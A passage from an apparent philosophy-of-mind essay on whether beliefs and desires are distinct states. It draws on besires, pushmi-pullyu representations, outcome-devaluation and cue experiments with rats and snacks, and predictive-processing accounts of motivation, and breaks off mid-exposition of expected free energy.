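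These are good objections to a *definition*, so Smith can't refute besires just by defining "belief" and "desire". They count less against the evidence and value tests, which don't need to explain belief from scratch. An experimenter who swaps the wires can use whatever she already knows about belief to check whether the agent has noticed. Sue does show that the evidence test can mislead on its own. An agent who stopped wanting the high tone as soon as she heard the low one would seem to have had only an expectation. The value test could correct this by showing whether she stopped pressing the key once the high tone had become unpleasant.

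Sobel and Copp allow that belief and desire may differ in their functional roles. They think the difference will involve many roles, including roles in inference, rather than a single contrast in how the states respond to a perception.

### Signals that describe and direct

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) thinks that some representations have both directions of fit. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, she names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. On her account, a representation's directions of fit depend on what it is for, not on how it responds to contrary perceptions, so Smith's argument doesn't apply directly.

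Her basic notion is the proper function of a type of thing, which is roughly whatever earlier examples did that explains why more of them keep appearing. The eyeblink reflex has the function of keeping things out of the eye, even though most blinks happen when nothing was going to hit it. A representation is *directive* if it has the proper function of guiding the mechanisms that use it to bring about what it represents. It is *descriptive* if those mechanisms, guided by it, can do their own jobs in the normal way only if what it represents is so. For example, someone's belief that there is an umbrella in the cupboard can help them stay dry in the normal way only if there is one there.

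A hen's food call meets both conditions. It brings the chicks to the place where she calls, and they can feed only if there is food there. Millikan assumes that the call leads directly to the movement, without the chicks first forming a belief that there is food, recalling that they want to eat, and inferring that they should go. She considers such signals more primitive than beliefs and desires, because an animal must be able to combine a pure description with a goal, or a pure goal with facts, before it can use either.

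As Millikan says, the hen's food call has two different contents, something like "here's food now" and "come here and eat". This is content-splitting again, though nothing has yet separated the two parts. Also, if a chick that had just eaten didn't come running, something about its own condition would be controlling how it responded to the call, and that condition would have at least part of the role of a desire.

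Human intentions are a better candidate for one content with both roles. Suppose the agent has decided to play the high tone at noon. Her brain needs a representation of this both to guide her hand and to plan the rest of her day. Millikan argues that storing the same thing twice would be wasteful, so the brain probably also uses the representation that guides the action to describe the future. In *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, Millikan (2001) connects this with effect codes, suggesting that the Theory of Event Coding needs a better theory of representation, in which the most primitive representations both state facts and direct action.

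The argument from waste makes a single vehicle plausible, but it doesn't show that the vehicle's two roles must change together. Suppose the agent hears that the key may be broken. She should tell a friend not to count on a tone at noon, but pressing the key may still be worthwhile. People often try things without counting on success. If her brain used one representation with a single strength for both planning and acting, she could lower her confidence only by lowering her commitment to trying. The brain must therefore have some way to adjust the two uses separately, even if it stores the intention only once.

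Another objection comes from within teleosemantics, the family of theories, including Millikan's, that explain what representations are about in terms of biological functions. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that the core of teleosemantics and Millikan's claim about simple representations together imply that *all* representations are pushmi-pullyu. That would include the beliefs and desires with which she contrasts them, and it would remove one of the main reasons for introducing the category.

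### Expectations that make themselves true

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), the American philosopher David Velleman held that to intend to do something is to expect to do it, where the expectation helps to bring the action about. An agent who intends to press the right key expects to press it, and she presses it partly because she expects to. Her expectation looks like a belief that also motivates action, as a desire does.

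But an expectation can bring about what it represents and still be only an expectation. A nervous pianist may stumble in a difficult passage because she expects to, though she doesn't intend to. *Against representations with two directions of fit* makes the general point that causing something is different from having a direction of fit towards it. A stone can break a window without having any direction of fit, and the belief that squirrel pelt is money may help make it money while remaining an ordinary belief.

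Velleman answers the pianist example by requiring an intention to depend on a desire for its own fulfilment. In his account, people want to understand what they are doing, which gives them a motive to do what they expect themselves to do. This deals with the stumble, but it also brings back a desire separate from the expectation. An agent who didn't care about understanding herself could have the same expectation without its moving her in this way. A Humean could accept most of this as a surprising theory of which desire motivates the agent.

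It makes no difference if the expectation never fails. *Against representations with two directions of fit* imagines one god whose beliefs are always true and another whose desires are always fulfilled. We would never see a mismatch, but if there were one, the first god's belief ought to change, while in the second god's case the world ought to change. Similarly, if an effect code always produced its tone, we would have no mismatches to observe and would have to interfere with the keys to find out what the code was doing.

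### One direction after all

A representation can guide action directly without having both directions of fit. Nanay (2013), in *Between Perception and Action*, calls the representations that directly guide our movements "pragmatic representations". A person picking up a cup has to represent its position, size and approximate weight to know where to reach, how wide to open her hand and how hard to lift. Nanay argues that these representations are perceptual states and are usually unconscious.

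He is critical of the belief–desire model, which he thinks fits only a small minority of our actions, but he also rejects Millikan's double direction of fit. In his view, what immediately precedes an action has a cognitive component, which represents the world, and a conative component, which moves the person to act. The pragmatic representation is the cognitive component and has only a mind-to-world direction of fit. If it misrepresents the size of a cup, the mistake is in the representation. Someone can also have the representation without acting, because the conative component is missing.

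One of Nanay's examples works rather like an evidence test. People put on goggles that shift their view to the left, then try to throw a ball into a basket. At first they miss to the left, but with practice they throw accurately. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw. Nanay argues that during this relearning their conscious experience of the basket and their beliefs about where it is stay the same, so the representation that guides the throw must be what changes. They keep trying to get the ball in throughout, so their misses correct that representation without weakening the goal.

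It isn't certain that a *perceptual* representation is changing here, because the brain might represent the basket's position correctly all along and adjust only how it turns positions into arm movements. A more serious objection for the Humean question is that Nanay says very little about the conative component, which he sets aside as hard to explain, partly because it is connected to the problem of free will. His two-part picture suits the Humean, who can put desire in the conative component, but we would need to know more about that component to say that it never uses the same codes as the other.

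### Why one number can't do both jobs

Strength of desire can't equal strength of expectation for every proposition, and no change of scale would help, because probabilities and desirabilities combine differently. Suppose the experimenter adds a third key, so that the next tone may be high, medium or low. Let A be "the high tone sounds" and B be "the medium tone sounds". The agent gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.3, and she values them at 10 and 5.

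The two tones exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

P(A or B) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, desirabilities average instead, with the probabilities as weights:

V(A or B) = (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 5) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 3.5 / 0.5 = 7

This fits how we ordinarily think about good news. If someone tells the agent that the next tone will be high or medium, she should be more confident of that than she was of either tone. But the news isn't as good as hearing that the tone will be high, since it could still be medium.

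If A and B are mutually exclusive and each has a nonzero probability, "A or B" is more probable than either but never more desirable than the better of the two. So no rule that makes more probable outcomes more desirable can hold for every proposition, whatever scale we use.

Lewis's desire-as-belief result concerns a different reduction, that of desires to beliefs about what is *good*. The argument from adding and averaging applies whatever we think about those beliefs.

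A defender of a single number might reply that probability and value could agree for particular outcomes. An agent might give the high tone 0.9 for both and the low tone 0.1 for both. If effect codes represented only particular outcomes, the brain would never have to assign a number to "high or medium". But the feature codes in ideomotor theory are general. A code for *high-pitched* covers high tones that are short or long, loud or quiet. If its activation measured probability, it would have to be at least as great as the activation for any more specific outcome it covers. If it measured desirability, it would have to fall somewhere between the activations for the best and the worst of them.

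The limit applies only to a single number. A single vehicle, such as a pattern of activity across many neurons or a string of numbers in a computer, can carry more than one quantity. It could carry each outcome's probability and that probability multiplied by the outcome's desirability. Unlike desirabilities, these products can be added. In the example they are 2 and 1.5, which sum to 3.5, and dividing by the total probability of 0.5 gives the correct desirability of 7. One code for the tone could therefore store everything the agent needs for both forecasting and choosing, as long as the system can change one of the stored numbers without having to change the other.

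## Whether anticipated outcomes drive action when they are no longer wanted

Psychologists use a procedure called outcome devaluation to test whether a brain can change how much an outcome matters without changing how strongly it expects that outcome. They let a person or an animal learn how to get something, then make that thing less attractive and see whether the learner still works for it.

### Two criteria and a lever

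The procedure tests for both of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria for goal-directed behaviour. A rat's lever press meets the belief criterion if the rat presses because it has learned that pressing produces food, and the desire criterion if it presses because it currently wants that food. We can learn little about either criterion just by watching a hungry rat press the lever, since earlier rewards may have built a habit in which the sight of the lever triggers the movement. Sanne de Wit and Anthony Dickinson used the same criteria to compare animals with people in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (2009).

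The model case is *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981). Rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. With the lever out of reach, the experimenters then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, so that it came to dislike that kind. They then gave the rats access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. Rats that had come to dislike the pellets they had worked for pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free ones.

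Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. No rat had pressed the lever and received a pellet it already disliked, so to press less, a rat had to combine what it had learned about the lever with a dislike it acquired later. The final test has to take place without food because, if pressing still produced pellets, eating them could teach the rat to stop, whether or not it remembered what the lever produced.

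A drop in pressing is therefore evidence that the rat meets both criteria. If pressing doesn't drop, we can't tell which criterion the rat fails, because it may have forgotten what the lever produces, or it may remember and press anyway.

### Full of popcorn and still pressing for it

Poppy Watson, Reinout Wiers and colleagues ran a human version in *Working for food you don't desire. Cues interfere with goal-directed food-seeking* (2014). Participants learned that one key earned chocolate Smarties and another earned popcorn. In a separate phase, without the keys, they learned which abstract patterns came before each snack. They then ate their fill of one snack.

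When participants could press freely with no patterns on the screen, they pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, as goal-directed agents should. But when the pattern for that snack appeared, they pressed more for it, and fullness did not reduce the pattern's effect.

Psychologists call this effect Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer, because a link learned by watching (pattern, then popcorn) affects an action learned by doing. The pattern could not have triggered the press directly, as it would in a habit, because nobody had ever pressed the popcorn key in response to it. The pattern and the key had only popcorn in common. The usual explanation, outcome-response priming, is that the pattern activates a representation of popcorn, which then activates the press that used to produce it. That representation is an effect code like the one for the high tone.

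*Pavlovian-instrumental transfer effects in individuals with binge eating* reports a very similar test. After people had filled up on a very tasty food, they pressed its key 5.85 times per trial and the key for a plainer food 8.29 times. The cue for the tasty food still increased the share of presses for that food, compared with a cue for no reward, and the increase was no larger in people who binged than in controls. But fullness was a fairly weak form of devaluation here. About 41 per cent of the free presses still went to the tasty food, so many of the people may have wanted a little more.

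Other ways of making an outcome less attractive have given similar results. Verhoeven, Watson and de Wit (2018), in *Failing to pay heed to health warnings in a food-associated environment*, gave people health warnings about one of two foods. People pressed more for the food they thought healthier when no cues were present, but a food cue shifted their responses towards the food it signalled, despite the warnings.

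Hogarth and Chase found the same with smokers in 2011. When shown pictures of cigarettes, smokers pressed more often on a key that had earned cigarettes, and neither smoking beforehand nor health warnings reduced this effect. In a follow-up by Hogarth, smokers took nicotine through a nasal spray or ate chocolate until they were full. Their choices shifted overall towards whichever reward was still attractive, but the pictures of cigarettes and chocolate influenced their choices about as much as before.

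Rats behave similarly. After they have eaten their fill of a food or acquired an aversion to it, a small piece of it can still get them to press for more, according to the review in *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* (Watson, Wiers and colleagues, 2018).

The review also counts an experiment by Garofalo and Robbins as devaluation. People learned to press keys to prevent unpleasant sounds in their headphones, and they kept responding to the warning cues after the experimenters took the headphones away. Taking the headphones away removed the reason to expect the sounds without making them any less unpleasant, so the experiment is closer to an evidence test. The response did not adjust as it would have if it had depended on a forecast of the sounds.

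### Responses that had led to a shock

In the studies described so far, participants had wanted the outcome at some point. Beckers, De Houwer and Eelen (2002) used an outcome that presumably nobody wanted, an electric shock that followed one of two responses. Participants then saw words on a screen and had to make one response to nouns and the other to verbs. Whether a word was pleasant was irrelevant to the task, but people were faster to make the response that had led to the shock when the word was unpleasant, and faster to make the other response when it was pleasant.

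Ideomotor theory can explain this result if the event file for the first response includes a feature such as *unpleasant*. An unpleasant word activates that feature, and the activation spreads to the movement. The result suggests that a bad outcome can prime the response that causes it. If the link between outcome and response included a desire for the outcome, we would have to say that these people wanted to be shocked.

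However, the effect was on speed, and the noun-or-verb rule had already determined which response was correct. Claes and colleagues tested something closer to a choice, in which one response could bring a lottery ticket and the other a shock. A cue for the shock did not make people choose the shock response more often, but participants really received the shocks, so they could learn from them during the experiment. The two results are compatible if the tendency is strong enough to speed up a movement that someone is about to make anyway but too weak to make her choose a shock.

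### Experiments in which value did matter

Watson and colleagues list four human studies in which devaluing an outcome reduced the effect of a cue. Two of them, by Allman and colleagues and by Eder and Dignath, used a task that resembled a stock market, and the experimenters told participants that one outcome had changed in value.

In another study, Eder and Dignath spoiled the taste of lemonade that participants could earn. The cue for the spoiled lemonade had less effect when participants had to stop at intervals during the test to drink what they had earned. When they received it in bottles to take home, the cue worked as before. Eder and Dignath concluded that the devaluation in earlier studies had been too weak. Watson and colleagues object that the test is supposed to withhold outcomes, and drinking the bad lemonade partway through provides one.

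The fourth study tested the weak-devaluation explanation directly. In *Evidence of a goal-directed process in human Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, Seabrooke, Le Pelley and colleagues (2017) had 60 people learn which key earned crisps and which earned popcorn. They then coated one snack in a paste of ground cloves and olive oil, and told participants they would have to eat everything they earned. Participants ended up rating the spoiled snack near the bottom of a seven-point scale, about five points below the other.

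The cue effect persisted even for the spoiled snack. Among the 50 people who knew which key earned which snack, a picture of the good snack raised choices of its key by 19 percentage points compared with a grey rectangle, and a picture of the spoiled snack raised choices of its key by 13 points. The difference between these effects was not statistically significant, and the data were about five times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one.

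Value still influenced choice. The reported differences imply that people chose the good snack about 93 per cent of the time when they saw its picture, 74 per cent with the grey rectangle and 61 per cent with the picture of the spoiled snack, so they mostly chose the good snack whichever image they saw. The effects of value and the picture were roughly additive.

Seabrooke and colleagues also point out a measurement problem. If people already choose the good snack 74 per cent of the time, its picture can increase that figure by at most 26 percentage points, whereas the other picture can have a much larger effect. The two pictures might therefore differ in strength even if their measured effects are similar. This weakens the claim that devaluation makes *no* difference to priming, but it doesn't explain why a picture should increase choices of a clove-covered snack at all.

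To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which each key earned two snacks, and they spoiled one snack on each key so that neither key was better overall. On each trial, participants saw a picture of a good snack from one key beside a picture of a spoiled snack from the other. If pictures prime keys regardless of value, their effects should have cancelled out, as they had when Robert Rescorla ran a similar experiment on rats in 1994. Instead, people strongly preferred the key for the good snack. They chose a given key 74 percentage points more often when the good snack pictured was its own than when it was the other key's.

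In a third experiment, priming and value favoured different keys. For example, both keys might earn cashews, while the left key also earned crisps and the right key popcorn, and the researchers had spoiled the crisps and popcorn with clove flavouring. A participant then saw pictures of cashews and crisps. Priming favoured the left key, because both snacks had followed it and only cashews had followed the right. But a participant who wanted to avoid the spoiled crisps should press the right key. People mostly avoided the spoiled snack in the picture, and changing which spoiled snack appeared changed their choices by 51 points.

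### Why the results disagree

Timing is one possible explanation. In a separate study, Watson and colleagues found that pictures of crisps or chocolate primed keys more often than pictures of lettuce or courgette did. Participants had liked some of these foods more than others from the start, so they may have formed stronger links for the tastier ones. Making a food less attractive after learning would not change those links. However, Verhoeven and colleagues gave some people the health warnings before learning and others afterwards, and the timing made no difference to the effect of the cues.

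Seabrooke and colleagues prefer a strategic explanation, in which people treat the picture as a hint about which snack is available. In their first experiment, and in several others that found no effect of devaluation, only one reward was available on each trial, and participants had to guess which. Consider someone who values popcorn at 1 and the spoiled crisps at 0.2. Without a picture, she thinks each key has a 0.5 probability of producing its snack, so the popcorn key is worth 0.5 to her and the crisps key 0.1. If she sees a picture of crisps and concludes that the probability is now 0.9 for the crisps key and 0.1 for the popcorn key, the crisps key is worth 0.18 and the popcorn key only 0.1. She then deliberately presses the crisps key because it has the higher expected value, even though she likes crisps less.

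This would also explain why value mattered so much when there were two pictures. Both snacks then seemed available, so people had no reason to settle for the worse one. Several findings support the idea. Verbal instructions about what a cue means can weaken its effect or even reverse it. In one of Hogarth's experiments, people learned that a beer cue signalled the availability of chocolate, and the cue made them press more for chocolate.

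But this explanation works only if the spoiled snack still has some positive value. If the participant values it at −0.2, she should press for popcorn whatever the picture shows. People who rated the snack very low, and had been told they would have to eat it, seem unlikely to have preferred it to nothing. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that some may not have believed they would have to eat it, and in fact nobody did. Some may also have enjoyed earning points.

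Experiments in which a cue stops predicting its outcome pose a more serious difficulty for the strategy explanation. Watson and colleagues report that people then say they no longer expect the outcome to follow the cue, but the cue still makes them press the key that used to produce it. A defender of the strategy explanation can reply that someone might doubt that popcorn will follow the cue by itself and still think that the cue shows which key will produce it. To test this, experimenters would have to ask people what they expect from the keys as well as from the cue.

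More recent studies have not settled the matter. *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT), instrumental outcome devaluation* reports that people whose free choices responded more to devaluation also tended to show a larger cue effect, with a correlation of 0.32. This is a little surprising if the cue effect does not depend on the outcome's value, and the study interprets it as a sign of goal-directed control. But people who had paid more attention to what each key did would probably score higher on both measures.

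Lingawi, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, found that a cue still biased rats towards the lever for a particular food after they had eaten their fill of it. Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, found the opposite. They suggest that eating a lot of one food may dull a rat's response to its taste and smell as well as making it less attractive. If so, satiety is a poor way to test the role of value, because it can also weaken the effect code itself. Devaluing the food with illness or cloves doesn't have this drawback, or has it to a lesser degree.

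### A model with two routes

De Wit and Dickinson try to combine priming and goal-directed choice in a version of Dickinson and his colleagues' associative-cybernetic model, which has two routes to action. One runs from outcome to response, so that thinking of popcorn activates the movement that used to produce it. This is the route ideomotor theorists study.

The other route runs from response to outcome to current value. When someone considers pressing the popcorn key, its link to popcorn activates a representation of the snack. Feedback from a separate incentive system then strengthens or inhibits the press, depending on how much she wants popcorn now. The model contains something like a belief about means (this key produces popcorn) and something like a desire (popcorn is worth this much to me now), both separate from the priming link.

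The model explains free pressing well. When someone who is full of popcorn considers both keys, the feedback inhibits the popcorn key and strengthens the chocolate key. The model also explains the experiment with cashews and crisps, because cashews prime both keys equally while the spoiled crisps inhibit the left key, so people choose the right key.

The model has more trouble with the basic finding that people press more when a cue activates the code for an unwanted snack. The incentive system should register the snack's low value and inhibit the press. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the model's defenders could attribute this finding to the measurement problem. The defenders would then have to predict that a picture of a single spoiled snack has no effect when both keys are initially equally attractive. This is a good test because simple priming predicts an effect.

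A second possibility is that some links from outcome to response bypass the incentive system. If an animal earns the same food many times in a row, each piece of food comes shortly before the next press, so the food can come to trigger pressing just as a light or a bell can. The food's current value would then have no effect on pressing. This can't be the whole explanation, because Watson's participants learned about both snacks in a random order and still showed the effect.

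Cues can also make people and animals respond more vigorously in general, whatever they are working for, as the patterns in Watson's snack experiment did. Lingawi and colleagues found that this general effect disappeared in rats that had eaten their fill, even of a food unrelated to the cue. *When cues take the wheel*, a review of how cues affect people with addictions and binge eating, also describes this contrast between the general effect and the pull towards a particular food. The general effect seems to depend on hunger rather than on wanting any one food, while the same cue's pull towards a particular food does not appear to need an appetite.

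### Does the primed press involve a desire?

Seabrooke and colleagues' first experiment comes close to a full value test, because they asked participants which key earned which snack and how sure they were. Confidence fell from 6.28 to 5.03 out of 7 during the experiment, but it was about the same for the spoiled snack as for the good one. When free to choose, participants strongly favoured the good snack. They therefore wanted the spoiled snack less but were about as sure how to get it. This is what a Humean expects, and it is evidence against the claim that a shared code stops belief and desire from varying separately.

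The cue effect is a further argument that an active effect code for popcorn is not the same thing as the desire for popcorn. If it were, it should stop favouring the popcorn key once the person no longer wants popcorn, and in many of these experiments it doesn't. So the code fails the value test, and the desire must depend on something else, such as the incentive system in de Wit and Dickinson's model. The code may still be part of how a desire moves the hand.

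A critic could object that the cue brings the desire back. Someone who is full of chocolate may want another piece when she sees a picture of it, and ratings taken before the test would miss this. The objection is stronger than it looks for the snacks with cloves, because the pictures showed them before the cloves were added. A picture of ordinary crisps may have made people want ordinary crisps, which were no longer on offer. To rule this out, experimenters could ask people how much they want the snack while the picture is on the screen, or offer them some. Without a separate measure, it would be circular to say that the cue must have revived the desire because the person pressed the key.

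If the argument succeeds, an anti-Humean may welcome it. After the thought of popcorn had come to mind, people who did not want any pressed a key that they knew would earn it. This looks like action without desire, which Humeans say is impossible.

The participants did have a relevant desire. They had agreed to take part, and in these experiments they generally had to press one of two keys. Their wish to do the task explains why they pressed a key at all, and the cue only influenced which one. Someone who wants a tin of soup and takes the nearest one has acted on a desire, even if she did not prefer that tin to the one behind it.

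The Humean can also reply that a primed press is not done for a reason. If the picture of popcorn biased someone towards pressing left, they did not press left *in order to* get popcorn, just as nobody in the shock experiment responded in order to get a shock. And if Seabrooke and colleagues are right that people choose the spoiled snack because it is better than nothing, a belief about which key will deliver a snack and a desire not to end up with nothing explain the press in the ordinary Humean way.

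This reply would be too easy if Humeans decided that a movement was not done for a reason whenever they couldn't find a desire behind it. They need an independent test, such as whether the person would adapt if the usual route to the outcome were blocked. Watson and colleagues mention the case of someone who is reminded of chocolate cake and heads for the bakery. If she were thoroughly sick of cake and had no other reason to go, but found the bakery closed, looked up another one, took a bus there and queued, it would be hard to call all of that a slip. A key press that takes about a second is weak evidence that anticipation without desire could produce such flexible behavior.

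## Predictive processing: desires as predictions, and preferences stored apart

In these experiments, the thought of a snack influenced a key press for a second or so. Some theorists think anticipation could even get someone to the bakery and back without any separate state of wanting. Their view belongs to predictive processing, in which perceiving and acting both reduce the gap between the brain's predictions and its sensory input.

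Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, distinguish two versions of predictive processing. In what they call optimistic predictive processing, predictions play the roles of both beliefs and desires. In preference predictive processing, the brain stores preferences separately from expectations. They argue that only the optimistic version conflicts with the Humean theory.

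### Predictions that resist the evidence

Suppose the agent's finger is resting on the right key. Her brain predicts the feeling of the key going down, but her senses indicate that the key is still up. Her brain can remove this prediction error by giving up the prediction, or by pressing the key so that the prediction comes true.

How far the prediction gives way depends on precision, which is the inverse of variance. The brain gives more weight to a signal that varies little. If the uncertainty about each signal follows a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average:

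estimate = (precision of prediction × prediction + precision of evidence × evidence) / (precision of prediction + precision of evidence)

If 1 means that the key is down and 0 means that it is up, the prediction is 1 and the evidence is 0. When the prediction has a precision of 9 and the evidence a precision of 1, the estimate is (9 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 10, or 0.9, so the brain still represents the key as almost fully down. When the precisions are reversed, the estimate is 0.1, and the brain represents the key as almost fully up.

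We can't tell from the formula whether her finger will move, though. To measure the error that remains, we can multiply each squared mismatch by its precision and add the results. With precisions of 9 and 1, this gives 9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.9. Reversing the precisions also gives 0.9, and pressing the key would remove all the error in either case. So something besides precision has to connect the prediction to her muscles.

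In the theory, this connection comes from proprioceptive predictions, which are predictions about how the body itself will feel. Junker and colleagues describe these predictions as activating reflexes, which contract the muscles until the body produces the predicted sensations. High precision keeps the prediction from being revised before the movement is complete.

The theory also has to explain why people act at all. A brain that only reduced prediction error could apparently succeed by staying in a dark, empty room, where its predictions would always be right. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that the brain makes optimistic predictions, such as that its blood sugar will stay at a healthy level. As someone in the dark room gets hungrier, this prediction becomes increasingly wrong, and she has to leave and eat to make it right. Some of these predictions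 are precise from birth, while others gain precision through repetition or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, ideological expectations have temporarily become more precise than bodily ones.

The philosopher Andy Clark draws the anti-Humean conclusion in *Beyond desire?* (2019). He treats desires as webs of prior "beliefs" that shape the brain's predictions, so that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire". In Junker and colleagues' summary, this construct is a counterfactual prediction, which is a prediction of what the agent would observe if she acted in a certain way. A precise prediction of hearing the high tone, for example, both represents what pressing the right key would lead to and gets her to press it. Clark accepts that people want things, but he thinks that wanting is a form of predicting and that desires differ in their timescale and precision.

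Such a theory is appealing partly because it might explain where goals come from. Saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable explains very little. Van de Cruys and colleagues think that a brain can use Bayesian inference to learn its goals, and to learn when to act on an optimistic prediction and when to revise it.

Another attraction of the theory is economy, but Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, doubts that it is really more economical. He imagines opening his front door and finding an elephant. If the brain passes on only a small error signal, it may need many guesses to work out what is there, which would be dangerous if the animal were a lion. If the signal is detailed enough to identify the elephant, the brain might as well pass on a description of it instead.

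### Held fixed or adjusted

Shea (2013), in *Perception versus action*, accepts that perception and action may use the same computation but thinks they use it very differently. In perception, the brain keeps adjusting its expectations until they match the input, while in action it holds a goal fixed and works out how to reach it. An error in an expectation can disappear without the agent doing anything, but an error relative to a goal disappears only if she acts. If her brain has a target for blood sugar and the level is too low, it can't remove the error by changing the target, so she has to eat. Shea concludes that a theory with such targets still has goals, even if many states fall between a pure goal and a pure expectation. He then asks what determines whether a given prediction works as an expectation or a goal.

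Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that direction of fit is never fixed, and depends on how confident the brain is that its own actions can bring about the predicted state. Their example is a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths. This self-image works as a goal at first, but she revises it when she discovers that she isn't very good, so something goal-like has become belief-like.

This explains how a state might move from one role to the other, which is what Shea wanted to know, but it doesn't show that there is only one role. The example also leaves out a common reaction, in which the child lowers her estimate of her ability at maths but still wants to be good at it and asks for extra lessons.

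The answer also ties wanting closely to confidence. Someone may badly want a job that she thinks she has one chance in twenty of getting. If wanting it consists in precisely predicting that she will get it, she should be astonished when she is rejected. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that motivation involves some distortion, and they cite evidence that depressed people are both more realistic and less motivated. That evidence seems to conflict with the evidence Bromwich cites that depressed people are unduly gloomy. Van de Cruys and colleagues also say that effective agents have to stay "sufficiently realistic", because expecting too much soon leads to disappointment. But the job applicant can be fully realistic about her chances and still apply.

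Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, object to the word "optimistic". An optimistic prediction is roughly one that we will get what we want, so it seems to presuppose desires. An ascetic might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation, and someone else a feast with friends. A defender of predictive processing could drop the word and list the predictions that have high precision in each person, but Sun and Firestone worry that the theory would then need a new entry for every behaviour it couldn't otherwise explain.

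They also point out that people often predict things they hope won't happen. Someone going on a night out may expect to drink too much, so she brings less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If confident predictions were self-fulfilling, her prediction should make her drink more, and her friends, who now expect the same thing, should encourage her to do so.

Defenders can reply that her forecast about the evening isn't a precise prediction of her arm raising a glass, so it has no direct connection to her muscles. That seems right, but it means that two equally confident predictions can have very different effects on what she does. A Humean who identifies desires by their role could say that predictions with the right connection to action function as desires. But the Humean would still want to know what gives them this connection, since it can't be the agent's confidence in the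 outcome.

### Reaching for a mug while watching the hand

When someone whose hand is by her side reaches for a mug, her brain starts the movement by predicting that her hand is already at the mug. If the prediction has a precision of 9 and the sensory evidence has a precision of 1, the averaging formula puts her hand nine-tenths of the way to the mug before it has moved. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, describe precision as zero-sum in these models, because giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. A prediction that works as a desire therefore can't also work as a belief that responds to evidence.

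This is why defenders assume that the brain turns down the sensory signals from a movement until the movement is complete. But people can monitor a reach while making it and correct it if something unexpected disturbs it, which they could hardly do if their brains represented the hand as already at the mug. Klein raises a similar objection in a note in an earlier paper, *What do predictive coders want?* If what we perceive is the brain's best prediction, and we act by predicting the goal, then we act by hallucinating that we have already reached it. Klein calls this absurd and suggests that an organism that predicted its *actions* instead could accurately represent both its present situation and its progress.

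Clark argues that the assumption isn't merely convenient, because movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease involve disruptions of this damping. That is evidence that damping helps people move, but not that they lose track of their hands whenever they reach for something.

One level of the brain's hierarchy could also represent where the hand is, and another where it should be. Yon and colleagues don't object to this. They allow that some levels may not distinguish belief-like from desire-like information, but hold that at least one level does. The two levels might even use the same code for the hand's position. So the reaching example counts against a single state with a single weight, but not against the shared-vehicle claim.

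Yon and colleagues' other example is addiction. Some people expect a drug to be unrewarding but still feel strongly compelled to take it, and there is evidence that separate mechanisms underlie liking and wanting. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can similarly feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect.

These cases seem less damaging than the reach for the mug. A single-state theorist can say that the person precisely predicts *taking* the drug while also predicting that it won't feel good. Those predictions have different contents, so a brain can hold both. A harder case would be a patient on a locked ward who craves the drug even though she is sure she won't get it, because her craving and her prediction are about the same thing.

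The preprint *Born to Act* instead links desire to the precision of policies for action. This would help explain compulsions, because an urge to check the door could be strong whatever the person believes about burglars. But *Born to Act* accepts the rather odd consequence that people subjectively desire their disorders of motivation even though they suffer from them.

### Learning that the water is contaminated

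Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that predictive solutions to the dark room problem either don't fit the evidence or would require too much computation. *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021) adds an argument from Lewis's claim that any values can be combined with any credences. Junker and colleagues explain this argument using a prediction that moves someone to drink, "when I am thirsty, I drink water".

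This prediction can move her only if ordinary evidence can't weaken it. Otherwise, a long period of thirst without water would count as evidence that she doesn't drink when thirsty, and she would be less inclined to look for water the longer she went without it. But the prediction also has to be open to revision to explain how she learns, because it should stop guiding her when she learns that the water is contaminated.

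If she revises the belief to "unless the water is contaminated, when I am thirsty, I drink water", she will also need exceptions for a dirty cup, for water that belongs to someone else, and for every other reason not to drink. Junker and colleagues find it implausible that even fairly simple creatures have beliefs this complicated. A Humean can say instead that she now prefers bottled drinks to tap water and that her other beliefs haven't changed.

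The example supports Humeans somewhat less than it seems to, because in decision theory, someone who learns about contamination has mainly changed a *belief*. She cares about her health as much as before, but drinking from the tap is less attractive because she now expects it to make her ill. Clark's webs of predictions could include a similar combination of a precise prediction of staying healthy and another that tap water will lead to illness. Outcome devaluation is a better test, because someone who is sick of popcorn hasn't learned anything new about how to get it.

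To use such a web, though, the brain would have to predict the result of drinking and compare it with staying healthy. The prediction has to change as she learns about the water, while the standard it is compared with stays the same. The other version of predictive processing works roughly this way.

### Scoring plans by expected free energy

Junker and colleagues trace the preference version to a 2015 paper by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. In this version, the agent compares possible policies, which here are plans of action. For each one, she asks what she would observe if she followed it, and gives the result a score called expected free energy. Lower scores are better:

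expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far a policy's predicted outcomes are from the outcomes the agent prefers. Ambiguity measures how uncertain her observations would be even if she knew the true state of her surroundings. A foggy room is more ambiguous than a clear one.

The standard models store this information in three matrices. Matrix A contains the probability of each observation in each hidden state, such as how likely the agent is to see red in a given room. Matrix B contains the probability of moving from one state to another under each policy. Matrix C contains the preferred outcomes as a probability distribution over observations.

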